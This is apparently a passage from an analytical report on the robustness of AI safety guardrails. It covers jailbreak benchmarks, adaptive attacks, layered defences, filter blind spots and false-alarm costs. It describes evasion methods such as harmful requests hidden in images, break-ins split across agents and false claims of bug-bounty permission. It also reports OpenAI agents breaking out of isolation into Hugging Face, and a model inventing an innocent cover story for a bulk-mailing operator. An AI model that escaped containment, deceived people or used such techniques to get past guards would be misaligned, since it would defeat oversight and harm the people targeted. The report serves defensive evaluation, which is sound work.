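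A count of zero also depends on the accuracy of the grading software. Timm and colleagues checked theirs by having people label 600 responses. The software had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 76%, just above the 75% threshold. In biology the grader missed a third of the real successes, so a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average and would usually fall below the threshold.

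The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, and their clean results in biology are weaker evidence than they appear, although the misses may have been mostly borderline answers and the expert's ten biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 did pass. The zeros for the stronger models seem more reliable. People also checked 200 responses to attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two companies, and found no real successes after a second look.

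### When the attacker may adapt

FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks because running them for hundreds of combinations would have cost too much. According to Timm and colleagues, these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, where static attacks stop making progress. The test therefore leaves out the attacks most likely to change the result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

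Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much more often attacks succeed when the attacker can adapt and try again. They built 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to manipulate another that is working as an agent. The attacking model sees how the defender responded and can change its approach, for up to 15 rounds. The defender remembers nothing from one round to the next. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded in the first round. Within 15 rounds, between 8.3% and 19.0% did, depending on the defender.

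Part of that rise would have happened without any adaptation. An attacker with a 1% chance per round who simply kept trying would succeed at least once in 15 rounds with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 0.14$$

Repetition alone could therefore explain the lower end of the range, but probably not 19%. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to compare their attacker with one that makes 15 attempts without seeing any responses. Either way, a test that stops after the first round greatly overstates how well a defender resists real attackers, who can try repeatedly.

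The benchmark also gives reason to doubt simple rankings. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario 60% of attacks on Opus succeeded, compared with only 7% of those on GPT-5.4. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one did alone, so a test with a single attacker probably misses many of them. These scenarios test whether agents can be manipulated, and the percentages may not carry over to requests for help with weapons.

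Researchers from several laboratories adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the original evaluations, attack success rates had been near zero for most of these defences. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Developers have begun to report more than one kind of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static and multi-turn jailbreaks. A multi-turn test is not necessarily adaptive, so readers also need to know whether the attacker could react.

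### Hours of expert work

Human experts naturally adapt, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has used them to attack guarded models since 2023. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that its testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without guardrails.

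The testers always succeeded in the end, so the Institute compares the strength of systems by how long the work took. For one model, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked on requests about biological misuse. For another model, released six months later, the expert had to develop a new attack and needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

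In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) calls expert time a rough metric. The 40-fold rise compares only two models, which the Institute does not name. The starting point was low because a publicly available attack still worked, so part of the gain may have come from fixing known weaknesses. But Davies also reports that the testers developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress, so the time they needed may understate how much the guardrails improved.

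The time also depends on who is attacking. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its own experts. Each winner of Anthropic's 2025 public challenge needed at least 33 hours, though the system and the questions were different.

Its testers found that the time needed to jailbreak a single model varied widely with the type of request. In one example from Davies, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours and one for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. Developers have put most of their effort into guarding against biological misuse, and some add classifiers that cover only that domain. Times also varied between companies, with some recent models taking the testers about half an hour and others about five hours.

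The UK AI Security Institute found little sign that more capable models are harder to fool. It compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. Differences in those scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The Institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into its guardrails.

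A capable model can have very weak guardrails. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without changes.

### The models of late 2026

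FAR.AI's comparison is a generation old. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google has released Gemini 4. The UK AI Security Institute has not published a comparable jailbreak test of these models. Its red team's posts from April to late November 2026 cover models that misbehave on their own and the monitors meant to catch them.

The newest outside figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public attack competitions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attack, of one or several turns, will get a model to help with a weapon. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, it is 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. These percentages are based on individual harmful answers, so they can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts of universal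 jailbreaks.

In November 2026 Gray Swan also held a public competition in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to guarded models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, the most robust of the 24 ranked models, to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least robust. Nearly three quarters of the participants never succeeded, while the other 1,179 produced more than 157,000 successes, over 130 each on average. The average success rate per attempt is therefore a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do.

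Developers' own results show improvement, with some setbacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures cover only the model's own refusals. FAR.AI attacked the whole system around GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak in that domain, probably because a filter blocked many requests before the model started to answer. In FAR.AI's test, the system stopped between 81% and 94% of plain cyber requests at that stage. The filter's role has not been proven, however, because the two tests also used different attacks.

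*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had adjusted the refusal boundaries of both models in the next release after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI had already been retesting its models against jailbreaks found earlier. Such retests can reveal a regression but can't prevent one, because each new model needs its own refusal training.

SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risks, also found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. It tested several versions with different guardrails switched on. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests about evading screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them without such classifiers. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused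 every such request. The versions with full production guardrails had refused them throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem.

Even a test of the finished product can go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a benchmark of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, which the group now runs regularly on models from ten developers. It began the repeated tests because developers report how safeguards performed at launch but not how they change afterwards. Between early October and early November 2026, most models' scores barely moved, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% within days.

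## Do several layers protect better than one?

Several layers protect better than one to the extent that they miss different requests. Suppose a guarded model has an input classifier, refusal training and an output classifier, and each of the three, tested alone, misses 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are unrelated, the input classifier passes a tenth of the harmful requests, the model answers a tenth of those, and the output classifier passes a tenth of the answers:

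$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their misses are independent, one harmful request in 1,000 gets past all three. A fourth layer of the same quality would reduce that to one in 10,000. Layering appeals to developers because three mediocre guards are much easier to build than a single guard that misses only one request in 1,000.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates assumes that the layers fail independently, meaning that a request that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Testing the layers one at a time can't show whether this is true. In the worst case, all three miss the same 10% of requests, and two of them add no protection.

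### What a small shared cause does

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from one cause that defeats all three together, perhaps a dangerous subject that the developer forgot to include in the rules behind all of them. That cause alone lets through a tenth of 10%, or 1% of harmful requests. Each layer misses another 9% for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide in all three layers only $0.09^3$ of the time, or about 0.07%:

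$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.09^3 \approx 0.011$$

Together, the three layers miss about 1.1% of harmful requests, 11 times as many as before, even though nine tenths of each layer's misses are still independent.

| Number of layers | Missed if independent | Missed if a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. If $n$ layers each miss a share $q$ of harmful requests, and a fraction $\beta$ of those misses comes from the shared cause, the whole stack misses

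$$P = \beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^n$$

Adding layers shrinks only the term with the exponent. To reduce $\beta q$, a developer has to build better layers or make them less alike.

The model comes from nuclear engineering. Reactors have duplicate pumps and power supplies for the same reason that chat assistants have several guardrails, but one event can disable the duplicates together. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1989) sets out methods for the US regulator to analyse such failures. Zio (2025) gives the example of the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which damaged the cables of several safety systems. He warns that analysts who leave such failures out will grossly underestimate the risk.

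The beta-factor model is crude. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a software manual, explains that the model assumes a shared cause disables every component in the group. A real cause might defeat only two layers out of three. The model also treats the cause as an accident that occurs at a steady rate, whereas an attacker looks for the shared weakness and, having found it, uses it every time. A $\beta$ measured on ordinary traffic can therefore be far too low for a determined attacker.

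### Where guardrails share a cause

Guardrails around one model usually check the same text, so a well-disguised request may get past all of them. Developers often make a classifier by fine-tuning a model from the same family as the one it guards, so the two can share blind spots from their original training. Anthropic trained its 2025 input and output classifiers on examples generated from one constitution, so any harm that document omitted would also have been missing from both classifiers' training.

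Layers from one company also depend on the same software. When Anthropic's prototype kept writing after its output classifier had flagged an answer, a second output classifier would not have helped. The drone described earlier has a similar weakness because the operator who approves a strike relies on the same camera as the recogniser.

Layers can also fail together without sharing any part, simply because some requests are harder to judge than others. Suppose half of all harmful requests are easy, so that each layer misses 2% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 18%. Each layer still misses 10% overall. Even if the three layers err independently on any given request, together they miss

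$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.02^3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.18^3) \approx 0.003$$

That is three times the 0.1% we would expect from multiplying the overall miss rates. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) credits this insight to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that independently developed versions of a program can fail on the same cases just because some cases are harder than others. Hiring a different company to build the second guard does not remove this cause of shared failures.

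### How often two guards miss the same thing

Yang measured the overlap for guards that check the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. The test used 1,119 written-out actions, 560 of which a guard should block as dangerous. One guard was a set of 174 fixed rules that each check the text of the proposed action for a pattern. The others were language models acting as judges.

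| Pair of guards | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of the two judges missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time. Under the beta-factor model, nearly half of each judge's misses would then have a shared cause. The fixed rules' misses overlapped with the judge's about as much as they would if the two were independent.

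To compare pairs whose members differ in accuracy, Yang calculates how many independent layers would produce the same result:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Here $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of dangerous actions that both guards miss, and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges in the table, $\ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105$ is about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. Every pair of judges was equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, while the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.1.

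The two judges in the table were both Claude models, but changing the supplier made little difference. A judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek overlapped with judges from OpenAI and Anthropic about as much as Anthropic's models overlapped with one another. The overlap seems to depend on how a guard reaches its verdict. The fixed rules only check whether certain text is present, while a language model judges what an action appears to be for, and a plausible purpose can mislead two models in the same way.

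Anthropic's probe and separate classifier also work from different signals, and they too made a better pair than two classifiers did. Safeguards can differ even more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists trained behaviour and detection, but also limits on a model's capabilities and on who has access to it. If a model never learned how to make a poison, it cannot explain it even to someone who has fooled every classifier.

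A layer whose errors are independent of another layer's can still miss many dangerous actions. On a set of actions involving cloud services and other subjects outside the rules' intended scope, the fixed rules missed 53% of the dangerous ones, so they let through about half of those the judge had missed. Yang then added rules for cloud services. These cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth, but the layers together caught no more dangerous actions than before, because the judges had already caught the ones the new rules covered. A developer who measures each layer alone could make an improvement like this without making the product any safer.

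A layer's value can also depend on whether a person is available to respond. One judge flagged 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. If a reviewer stops all 47, the judge's miss rate is 1.4%, the lowest in the test. If nobody responds and the actions go ahead, its miss rate is 9.8%, which is ordinary for the test.

The good result for rules plus a judge rests on only seven cases that both missed, and Yang's statistical tests could not confirm that the two fail independently. On 558 harmful scripts that another research team collected, the pairs of rules and judges fell about midway between independence and complete overlap. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the guards, and someone who knows the fixed rules can write an action that matches none of them.

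### When the attacker targets the stack

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built an open-source version of the kind of layered system that Anthropic and OpenAI use, so that they could attack it and publish the results. The guarded model was Qwen3-14B, a Chinese model that anyone can download. For the input and output classifiers, they gave a smaller general-purpose model instructions and a few examples, without further training.

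This prompted classifier did better than several models that companies had built specifically as guards. On ClearHarm, a set of requests about catastrophic misuse that have no innocent reading, it cut the success rate of existing attacks to 0%. But an attack that targeted the layers one after another succeeded 71% of the time.

The researchers set the classifiers' thresholds so that the system refused 15% of harmless requests. They call that rate impractically high, so a commercial version would probably have been weaker. But the input and output classifiers were the same model with similar instructions, and less similar layers might have held up better. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that defence in depth works against most existing attacks, and that the open classifiers available to developers are too weak.

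If the layers are independent, multiplying their miss rates estimates how often a given prompt will get past all of them, but not how much work an attacker must do if they can study the layers and keep trying.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Their software adapted its prompts to whatever defence it faced. Without any safeguard, 74% of attacks succeeded. A guard classifier alone reduced this to 3%, and all seven safeguards together to 2%, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The researchers therefore also attacked the other six without the guard classifier:

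| Six safeguards, without the guard classifier | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Predicted by multiplying the six separate rates | 14% |
| Predicted from the requests on which all six had failed separately | 47% |
| Measured against the assembled stack | 57% |
| Measured against the best single safeguard | 65% |

The 14% comes from multiplying the six safeguards' separate rates, which ranged from 65% to 75%. It is far too low because most of the six did almost nothing against this attack. The bare model already withheld about a quarter of the harmful answers, and the multiplication counts that quarter again for each safeguard. The 47% allows for this overlap but is still too low. All six layers together beat the best single layer by about 7 percentage points, but in the four pairs the researchers tested, adding a second layer gave no measurable benefit over the stronger layer alone.

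The same experiment shows that a layer can still fail when it uses a different signal from the others. A probe on the model's internal activations blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the 100 prompts that the adaptive software produced. On Llama 2, a model with stronger refusal training, a similar probe blocked 49% of such prompts. Anthropic's probe is more elaborate and guards a far more capable model, so it may do better, but these results are a reason to test it against attacks aimed at the probe.

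Some of the layers that seemed useless may still help against other attackers. One filter blocked every prompt from an older, cruder kind of attack but none from the adaptive software. The guard classifier let through 3% against that software and 19% against a second adaptive attack. Testing with only one type of attack can therefore greatly overstate or understate a layer's value.

Extra layers can also interact in harmful ways. Together, the seven safeguards refused 83 of 100 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. This happened because some safeguards change the prompt or instructions that the model receives, which changes what the other layers judge.

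### Layering or investment?

The best-defended commercial models have several layers. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, both combine refusal training with separate classifiers. OpenAI has since extended this approach to cover models before release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, describes "defense in depth across the model lifecycle" in three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). When its own staff begin to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it adds protection against misuse by customers.

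OpenAI published this after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models inside and outside the company. That is a good argument for a second layer of a different kind, since a monitor can detect a model that has escaped its sandbox.

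The three stages apply at different times, however, so their effects should not be multiplied together as if they were three filters on one request. A sandbox used during research does not stop a customer's jailbreak a month later; only the measures around the released model can. For outside users, SC Media reports that OpenAI may block an answer, send the request to a less capable model, or refer the case for automated and human review. The review considers repeated behaviour, so it should catch some users whom the classifiers miss.

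It is hard to tell how much of these models' resistance comes from having layers, because the companies that use the most layers also seem to spend the most on each. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. The UK AI Security Institute attributes differences in robustness mainly to developers' effort. A company that put the same effort into a single classifier might do nearly as well.

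Comparisons within one company are more informative because they change the number of layers and keep most other things the same. When Anthropic replayed its attackers' prompts in 2025 with parts of the defence removed, the output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had got past refusal training and the input classifier. But the attackers had written those prompts to beat the full system, and might have done better against the reduced versions if they had written prompts for those instead.

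SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra give a different reason for layering. The model's own refusals had weakened in an early version, but its other guardrails compensated until SecureBio reported the problem. Layers can provide this kind of protection even if they can't withstand a skilled attacker, as long as one mistake by the developer doesn't break all of them.

There is also good evidence that improving a layer can help more than adding another. Testers found high-risk vulnerabilities about half as often after Anthropic replaced two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. In the experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed, one competent classifier provided nearly all the protection of seven safeguards.

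Investment therefore probably explains more of the gap between companies than the number of layers does. A direct test would compare one classifier with a stack of three built for the same total cost. Both would be set to block the same share of harmless requests, and the same people would attack each.

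## What can a filter not see?

Extra layers and better training do little for a guard that never receives the information that makes a request harmful. Retraining on more examples can help a guard that receives this information but misjudges it. When the information is missing, the developer has to supply another input, and sometimes no available input contains it.

### The same request as text and as an image

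Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two faults by sending 100 harmful requests, each in two versions, to models that accept both text and images. One version was ordinary text. The other was a picture of the same plain words, with only a fixed, harmless sentence in the text field.

Three guards checked the requests before they reached the model. WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 accept only text, while GuardReasoner-VL accepts text and images. The researchers repeated the test with 100 ordinary harmless requests and with 100 "tricky" ones, which are harmless but resemble harmful requests. The table shows how many requests in each set of 100 the guards blocked.

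| Guard | Version | Harmful | Tricky harmless | Ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

The two text-only guards let through all 300 images, harmful and harmless alike, so their output gave no information about whether a request was harmful. The results for the harmful requests alone would make the guards look like poor detectors of harmful images. But the test software had removed the picture before calling them, so they checked only the harmless sentence in the text field and correctly passed it.

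Interpreting GuardReasoner-VL's result also requires the harmless requests, because a guard that blocked everything would do just as well on the harmful ones. GuardReasoner-VL blocked only 11 of the 100 ordinary harmless images, so it was telling requests apart, though it did badly on the tricky ones. A rule wrapper can also miss what is in a scene. The invented drone's class condition, for example, receives only the recogniser's label.

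The amount of harm that gets past a text-only guard depends on the model it protects. InternVL3, a small open model, refused most of the image requests and gave harmful answers to 8% of them with no guard, and to 7% and 9% with the two text-only guards. Pixtral, another open model, gave harmful answers to 60% with no guard, 59% and 61% with the text-only guards, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL, which also checks images.

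Giving a guard more input can make it miss more attacks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested guards on a simulated household robot that received dangerous instructions. Llama Guard 3 Vision missed 40% of attacks when it checked only the text of the instruction, and 54% when it also received the robot's camera image. For another guard, EMBGuard, the figure rose from 33% to 64%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the image dilutes the warning signs in the text. In their test the text already contained the danger, whereas in the test by Zhang and colleagues only the picture did.

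### Who refused the request?

Published safety figures usually count guard blocks and model refusals together. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers can separate the two counts without running any new tests. When a guard blocks a request, the software returns a fixed message and never sends the request to the model, so no request can count as both a block and a model refusal. They counted blocks by searching for that exact message and used a language model to identify refusals among the other responses. The guard's share of the refusals is then

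$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{guard blocks}}{\text{guard blocks} + \text{model refusals}}$$

They calculated this for WildGuard in front of both InternVL3 and Pixtral. They used two methods to disguise the text of the harmful requests in some of the tests.

| What the guard received | Guard blocks per 100 | Model refusals per 100 | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless sentence, with the request in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
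| The disguised text that the attacker sent | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

An attacker can bring about either of the first two situations. The third can't occur in real use, because the guard would need the plain request that the attacker has hidden. It can occur in a test, where the software stores the plain request next to the disguised one and may pass the plain one to the guard by mistake. With the same guard, attack success was about 1% when this happened and 25% to 48% when the guard received what the attacker had sent. This mistake could easily make a guard seem much better than it is.

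Other kinds of defence can also look better than they are when testers mistakenly give them the plain request instead of the disguised text. ECSO has the model recheck its own answer when an image accompanies the request. In the most extreme case, adding an unrelated image to trigger this recheck cut attack success by 63 percentage points when ECSO received the plain request, but by only 3 points, too small a cut to distinguish from chance, when it received the disguised text. SemanticSmooth, which rewords the incoming prompt several times and takes a majority vote on the answers, did about equally well either way. Against one disguise, it cut attack success on InternVL3 from 57% to 2% or 3%. It does not have to recognise the hidden request, so it gains little advantage when a tester reveals it.

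Zhang and colleagues also examined the code of four other test programs and a widely used benchmark. Some stored the two versions of a request in a way that makes the mistake easy, but the researchers found no published result inflated by it. Their audit is a reason to check how a guard was tested, but not to dismiss published figures in general.

The attribution problem is more widespread because it arises whenever a study reports only the total. When the requests were in images, InternVL3 behind WildGuard refused 91 of 100, and InternVL3 behind GuardReasoner-VL refused all 100. WildGuard contributed none of its system's 91 refusals, while GuardReasoner-VL contributed 99. A developer who chose WildGuard because of the 91 refusals and put it in front of Pixtral would get harmful answers to 59% of the same requests. FAR.AI's comparison of four companies also measured whole systems, so it supports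 conclusions about those systems but not about their filters alone.

The share of requests a guard blocks can overstate how much harm it prevents. Against one disguise, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 requests to Pixtral, but attack success fell only from 60% to 44%, because some of the blocked requests would have failed anyway. To measure how much protection a guard adds, testers need to run the same attacks with and without it, as Anthropic did when it replayed its attackers' prompts in 2025.

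### Harm spread over harmless steps

A filter can classify each request reasonably and still miss harm that comes from combining them. Security staff routinely scan servers, check for leaked passwords and write scripts that log in to many machines. An attacker can combine the same steps to break into a company.

*Keep going bro you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, describes real cases from the prompt logs that AI tools leave on their users' computers. The operators of one toolkit, Hephaestus, had divided break-ins among more than a dozen specialised AI agents, with 15 playbooks that each covered one stage. No agent held the whole objective. Talos found that the operators had succeeded several times, mainly in Southeast Asia, with almost no sign that a guardrail had intervened.

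An exchange classifier reads the whole conversation, but it would miss a plan split among agents in separate conversations. Developers could look for patterns across one customer's conversations, as some already do after the answers have been sent. Those patterns would be much harder to find if an attacker spread the work over several accounts or several companies' models.

The decisive fact may also emerge only after the model has helped. In another case, a user with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to test a home network's defences against floods of traffic. The model asked some questions and then built it. The user apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, which could flood someone else's network, but this came out only later in the conversation. The model then objected repeatedly, but the user already had the basic tool.

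### Who is asking, and with what authority?

A company's security tester and a criminal can send exactly the same words. A filter that receives only those words must treat them alike. If a share $h$ of the people who send a certain request mean harm, the filter is wrong about $h$ of them if it lets the request through and about $1-h$ if it blocks it. Its error rate on that request therefore can't fall below

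$$\min(h,\; 1-h)$$

Suppose 5 out of 100 senders are attackers. The filter can either answer everyone, which helps the five attackers, or block everyone, which turns away 95 honest people. Blocking makes sense only if the developer considers one missed attack at least 19 times as bad as one mistaken block. Better training could help the filter estimate $h$, but it could not reveal which five senders are attackers.

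Most of the attackers in the logs got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques. According to Cisco Talos, they usually just said something like "I'm allowed to do this". Many claimed to own the target or to be taking part in a bug bounty, and the models often accepted this without checking. Talos reports cases, not rates, so its findings can't be compared with attack success rates from laboratory tests. It mostly describes models that agreed or objected, so its findings are better evidence about refusal training than about separate classifiers.

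In one case, the operator of a bulk mailing system wanted to email tens of millions of people. The model objected that the recipients had not signed up with the operator's website and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator claimed that these people were former users of the site, the model withdrew its objection and invented an innocent reason why the address lists carried the names of other companies and products. It could not verify the claim from the conversation alone, but it should have been more suspicious, because the operator had elsewhere described the lists as separate groups of shoppers and gamers.

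Some models asked for evidence of permission. When one user wanted to test a company's systems, the model requested a link to a bug bounty programme or a written agreement that set out what the user could test. In other conversations, repeating the words "bug bounty" was enough. A document pasted into the chat still comes from the user, who could have forged it. To establish authority, the system needs a source that the user doesn't control, such as a verified identity or confirmation from the owner of the target. OpenAI uses one such source when it refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky, though a good account record does not prove permission to test a particular company.

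Cisco's advice to potential victims also relies on information beyond the prompt. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the company wants businesses to log what AI agents do on their networks and quotes its warning, "Don't trust model guardrails".

A filter can also lack the rule it needs to apply. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) presents a benchmark in which the correct verdict on the same image changes with the policy in force. A filter can handle such a change only if it receives the current policy with the image or its developer retrains it for each new policy.

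### New prompts and new kinds of text

Even when guards are given the relevant text, they can do much worse on prompts unlike those they were trained on. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best of the ten overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

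These two percentages are not directly comparable because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A guard that lets nearly everything through would score much better on the public set.

Young's totals make it possible to calculate roughly how many harmful prompts each guard caught. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or 767. It judged 49 of the new prompts correctly, and at most 10 of those were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts. The other 718 to 728 must be among the 800 public ones. The same calculation for four other guards gives these results:

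| Guard | Published accuracy, public prompts | Published accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29% to 36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37% to 44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43% to 50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46% to 53% |
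| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19% to 27% |

The three strongest guards did get much worse. But Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its published drop of 26 points comes from the different mix of prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy fell least, and Young suggests that it may therefore be a better choice against unfamiliar attacks, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. In 11% of cases it answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict.

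The drop may have occurred because developers had trained their guards on the public prompts, though Young could not prove this. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes another guard, whose developers did find test prompts in its training data. When they removed the affected category from one test, the share of attacks caught fell only from 80.6% to 78.4%. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a far larger gap for a detector that got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data but caught no harmful prompts in a set of 200 it had not seen before. However, its developers had built it to detect prompt injection, so the second test partly measured a task it was not designed for.

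The new prompts also differed in kind, because Young wrote them to sound like professional requests and may have favoured approaches that seemed likely to succeed. Taken together, the ten guards let through 87% of the 28 prompts with a business setting. In one of Young's examples, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into the customer's supplier database. A real supplier might ask the same thing, so part of the apparent inaccuracy is probably because the guards can't tell who is asking.

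The nearest successor from 2026, *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues), tests guards on new kinds of text instead of new requests. It runs 18 guards on prompts from public collections, on the reasoning that four models wrote before answering those prompts, and on the answers. It scores the guards by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a guard misses harmful text or flags harmless text. WildGuard scored 86 on prompts, 70 on answers and 60 on reasoning. The best guard on reasoning, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 88 on prompts, 86 on answers and 84 on reasoning, so a large drop is not inevitable.

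*UniGuard* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such drops. It examined how a small version of Qwen3Guard internally represents the same harmful case in different formats, such as a user's prompt or a record of an agent's actions. The guard did not place these versions close together. After ordinary further training, a case's closest match was the same case in another format only about 18% of the time.

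## What do false alarms cost?

Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it block more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier blocks are harmless.

### Rare harm, frequent false alarms

Suppose users have 10 million exchanges with a guarded model, and 100 of them are harmful. The 100 is an assumption, because nobody can count the harmful exchanges that every check missed. The guard catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest, which is about the rate at which Anthropic's 2026 weapons classifiers refused real traffic.

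$$100 \times 0.95 = 95 \qquad\qquad 9{,}999{,}900 \times 0.0005 \approx 5{,}000$$

The guard blocks about 5,000 harmless exchanges and 95 harmful ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct. For half of its blocks to be correct, it would have to wrongly block only one harmless exchange in about 105,000, rather than the current one in 2,000.

More generally, if a share $\pi$ of exchanges is harmful, and the guard blocks a share $r$ of the harmful ones and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then the share of its blocks that are correct is

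$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

With 1,000 harmful exchanges instead of 100, 16% of the guard's blocks would be correct, even though its accuracy on each kind of exchange would be the same.

A guard that is usually wrong when it blocks can still be worth having. Let $M$ be the cost of missing a harmful request and $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. If a request has a probability $p$ of being harmful, blocking it makes sense when $pM$ is greater than $(1-p)B$, which means when

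$$p > \frac{B}{B+M}$$

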